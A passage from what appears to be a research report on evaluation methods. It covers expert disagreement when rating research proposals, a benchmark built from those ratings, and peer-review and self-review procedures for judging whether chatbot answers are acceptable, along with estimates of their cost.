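| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement. Agreement rose only for judgments in which researchers were strongly confident, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. That is few enough that the nine-point rise could be due to chance. Researchers could also change their confidence during discussion, so the "strong" rows don't cover the same comparisons before and after. Still, averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, which suggests that any benefit came from exchanging reasons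 and not just from combining two opinions.

A language model sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

- In 23%, researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations.
- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.
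- In 6%, both found the text confusing.
- In 5%, it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question it was written for.

Only about a quarter of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread something or didn't know of earlier work, both of which a colleague can correct. The rest had other causes. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple and necessary first step, while a colleague thought it lacked novelty. Although they understood each other, neither changed their ranking.

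For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a single researcher had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. The benchmark can check whether a model recognises clear differences in quality, but not how it handles the many proposals on which experts disagree.

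The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Part of the problem was that many models focused on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, even though the instructions told both them and the researchers not to. Hiding that question from five leading models raised their accuracy by 17 points on average, although only 18 pairs allowed this comparison.

### Which procedures work for open-ended answers

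Majority voting is suitable for choosing between acceptable answers when a project needs one winner and has asked the right people. It is a poor way to decide whether an answer is acceptable, as the antidepressant example shows. Weighting votes by reliability can also penalise people with unusual tastes.

Adjudicators can check whether an objection is correct, but they have no special authority over taste. How a project selects them also matters. For *RAVEL* (2026), two people scored each text written by a language model, and the project averaged their scores. The five experts who had agreed most with the other annotators then rechecked all the annotations. Choosing reviewers by agreement should produce consistent scores, but it favours people with typical preferences, who may be more likely to "correct" an unusual judgment.

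Peer review and self-review can work if annotators don't have to agree on a winner. The VariErr procedure, in which annotators judge whether a reason makes sense for a label, could be adapted as follows:

1. Each annotator rates every answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable for a stated audience, or says that they are unsure, and writes a reason.
2. Annotators say which answer they prefer, with "no preference" as an option.
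3. Some weeks later, they see all the reasons without names, including their own, and judge whether each one supports the acceptability rating.
4. The project removes ratings that their authors withdraw, and flags for a closer look any that peers reject. It leaves the preferences as they are.

Answer A advises skipping the antidepressant for a few days. The objection that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms supports a rating of "unacceptable" if someone confirms the medical claim. The objection that the answer sounds cold supports only a preference for the other answer. Some of the six people who preferred A may have overlooked the risk, and they can now withdraw their approval. If all four objectors had misread the advice, they could withdraw their objections instead, and the vote of six to four would then mean only that the group slightly preferred A.

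No published study seems to have put open-ended chatbot answers through this kind of review, though one may exist under a different name. *TASTE* comes closest, but its researchers revised scores and did not judge whether each other's reasons were valid. In *Not What, But How* (2026), two people marked an LLM judge's labels on chatbot replies as correct or incorrect, then met to resolve their disagreements. Because the labels came from an LLM, the study can't show how people respond to a colleague's reasons or reconsider their own.

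There is better evidence that people can improve answers by revising them, but it comes from tasks with known solutions. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people questions with earlier answers that they could keep or change. On average, accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on multiple-choice mathematics questions and from 38% to 40% on questions about time. People also became better at guessing a film reviewer's rating, which sounds subjective but has a recorded answer. A story or a piece of advice has no recorded answer, so researchers would have to measure improvement another way. They could check whether new annotators find the reviewed ratings more convincing than the originals, without knowing which are which.

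The procedure may also work less well here than on sentence pairs, because plausible reasons are easy to write and easy to accept. "Too long", "not detailed enough" and "friendly tone" can all be true of an answer, and a reviewer who wants to be fair may approve every one, in which case the review would remove almost nothing. Asking reviewers whether a reason justifies calling the answer unacceptable sets a higher bar. A project could also plant some bad reasons, such as a complaint about a sentence that isn't in the answer, to see whether reviewers reject them.

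An annotator's preference can't be corrected the way a misreading can. If an annotator prefers the shorter answer, neither self-review nor peer review can show that the preference is mistaken. Self-review can usefully establish that the preference is stable, but peer review would probably just favour popular tastes. The adapted procedure therefore reviews only acceptability.

The greatest practical obstacle is that the number of possible answers is unlimited. Once annotators have checked the labels for a pair of sentences, every future model can be scored against them, but each new chatbot writes new answers that someone has to rate. Suppose a project tests five chatbots on 500 prompts, and four annotators write a reason for each rating. They produce 10,000 reasons, and if all four judge every reason, they make 40,000 judgments. At 28 seconds per judgment, the pace in the VariErr study, the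 review takes 311 hours, not counting the original ratings. Each additional chatbot adds 62 hours, and long answers would take more time than single sentences.

Having experts judge open-ended answers is expensive. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that expert evaluation of chatbots' replies to people seeking counselling took 218 hours and cost $10,528, including $4,000 for calibration and training before the main work began.

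Reviewing only the answers whose acceptability annotators disagree on would save most of the review time. If they split on a quarter of the 2,500 answers, the review would take about 78 hours instead of 311. The project would also need to review a random sample of the answers that everyone accepted.
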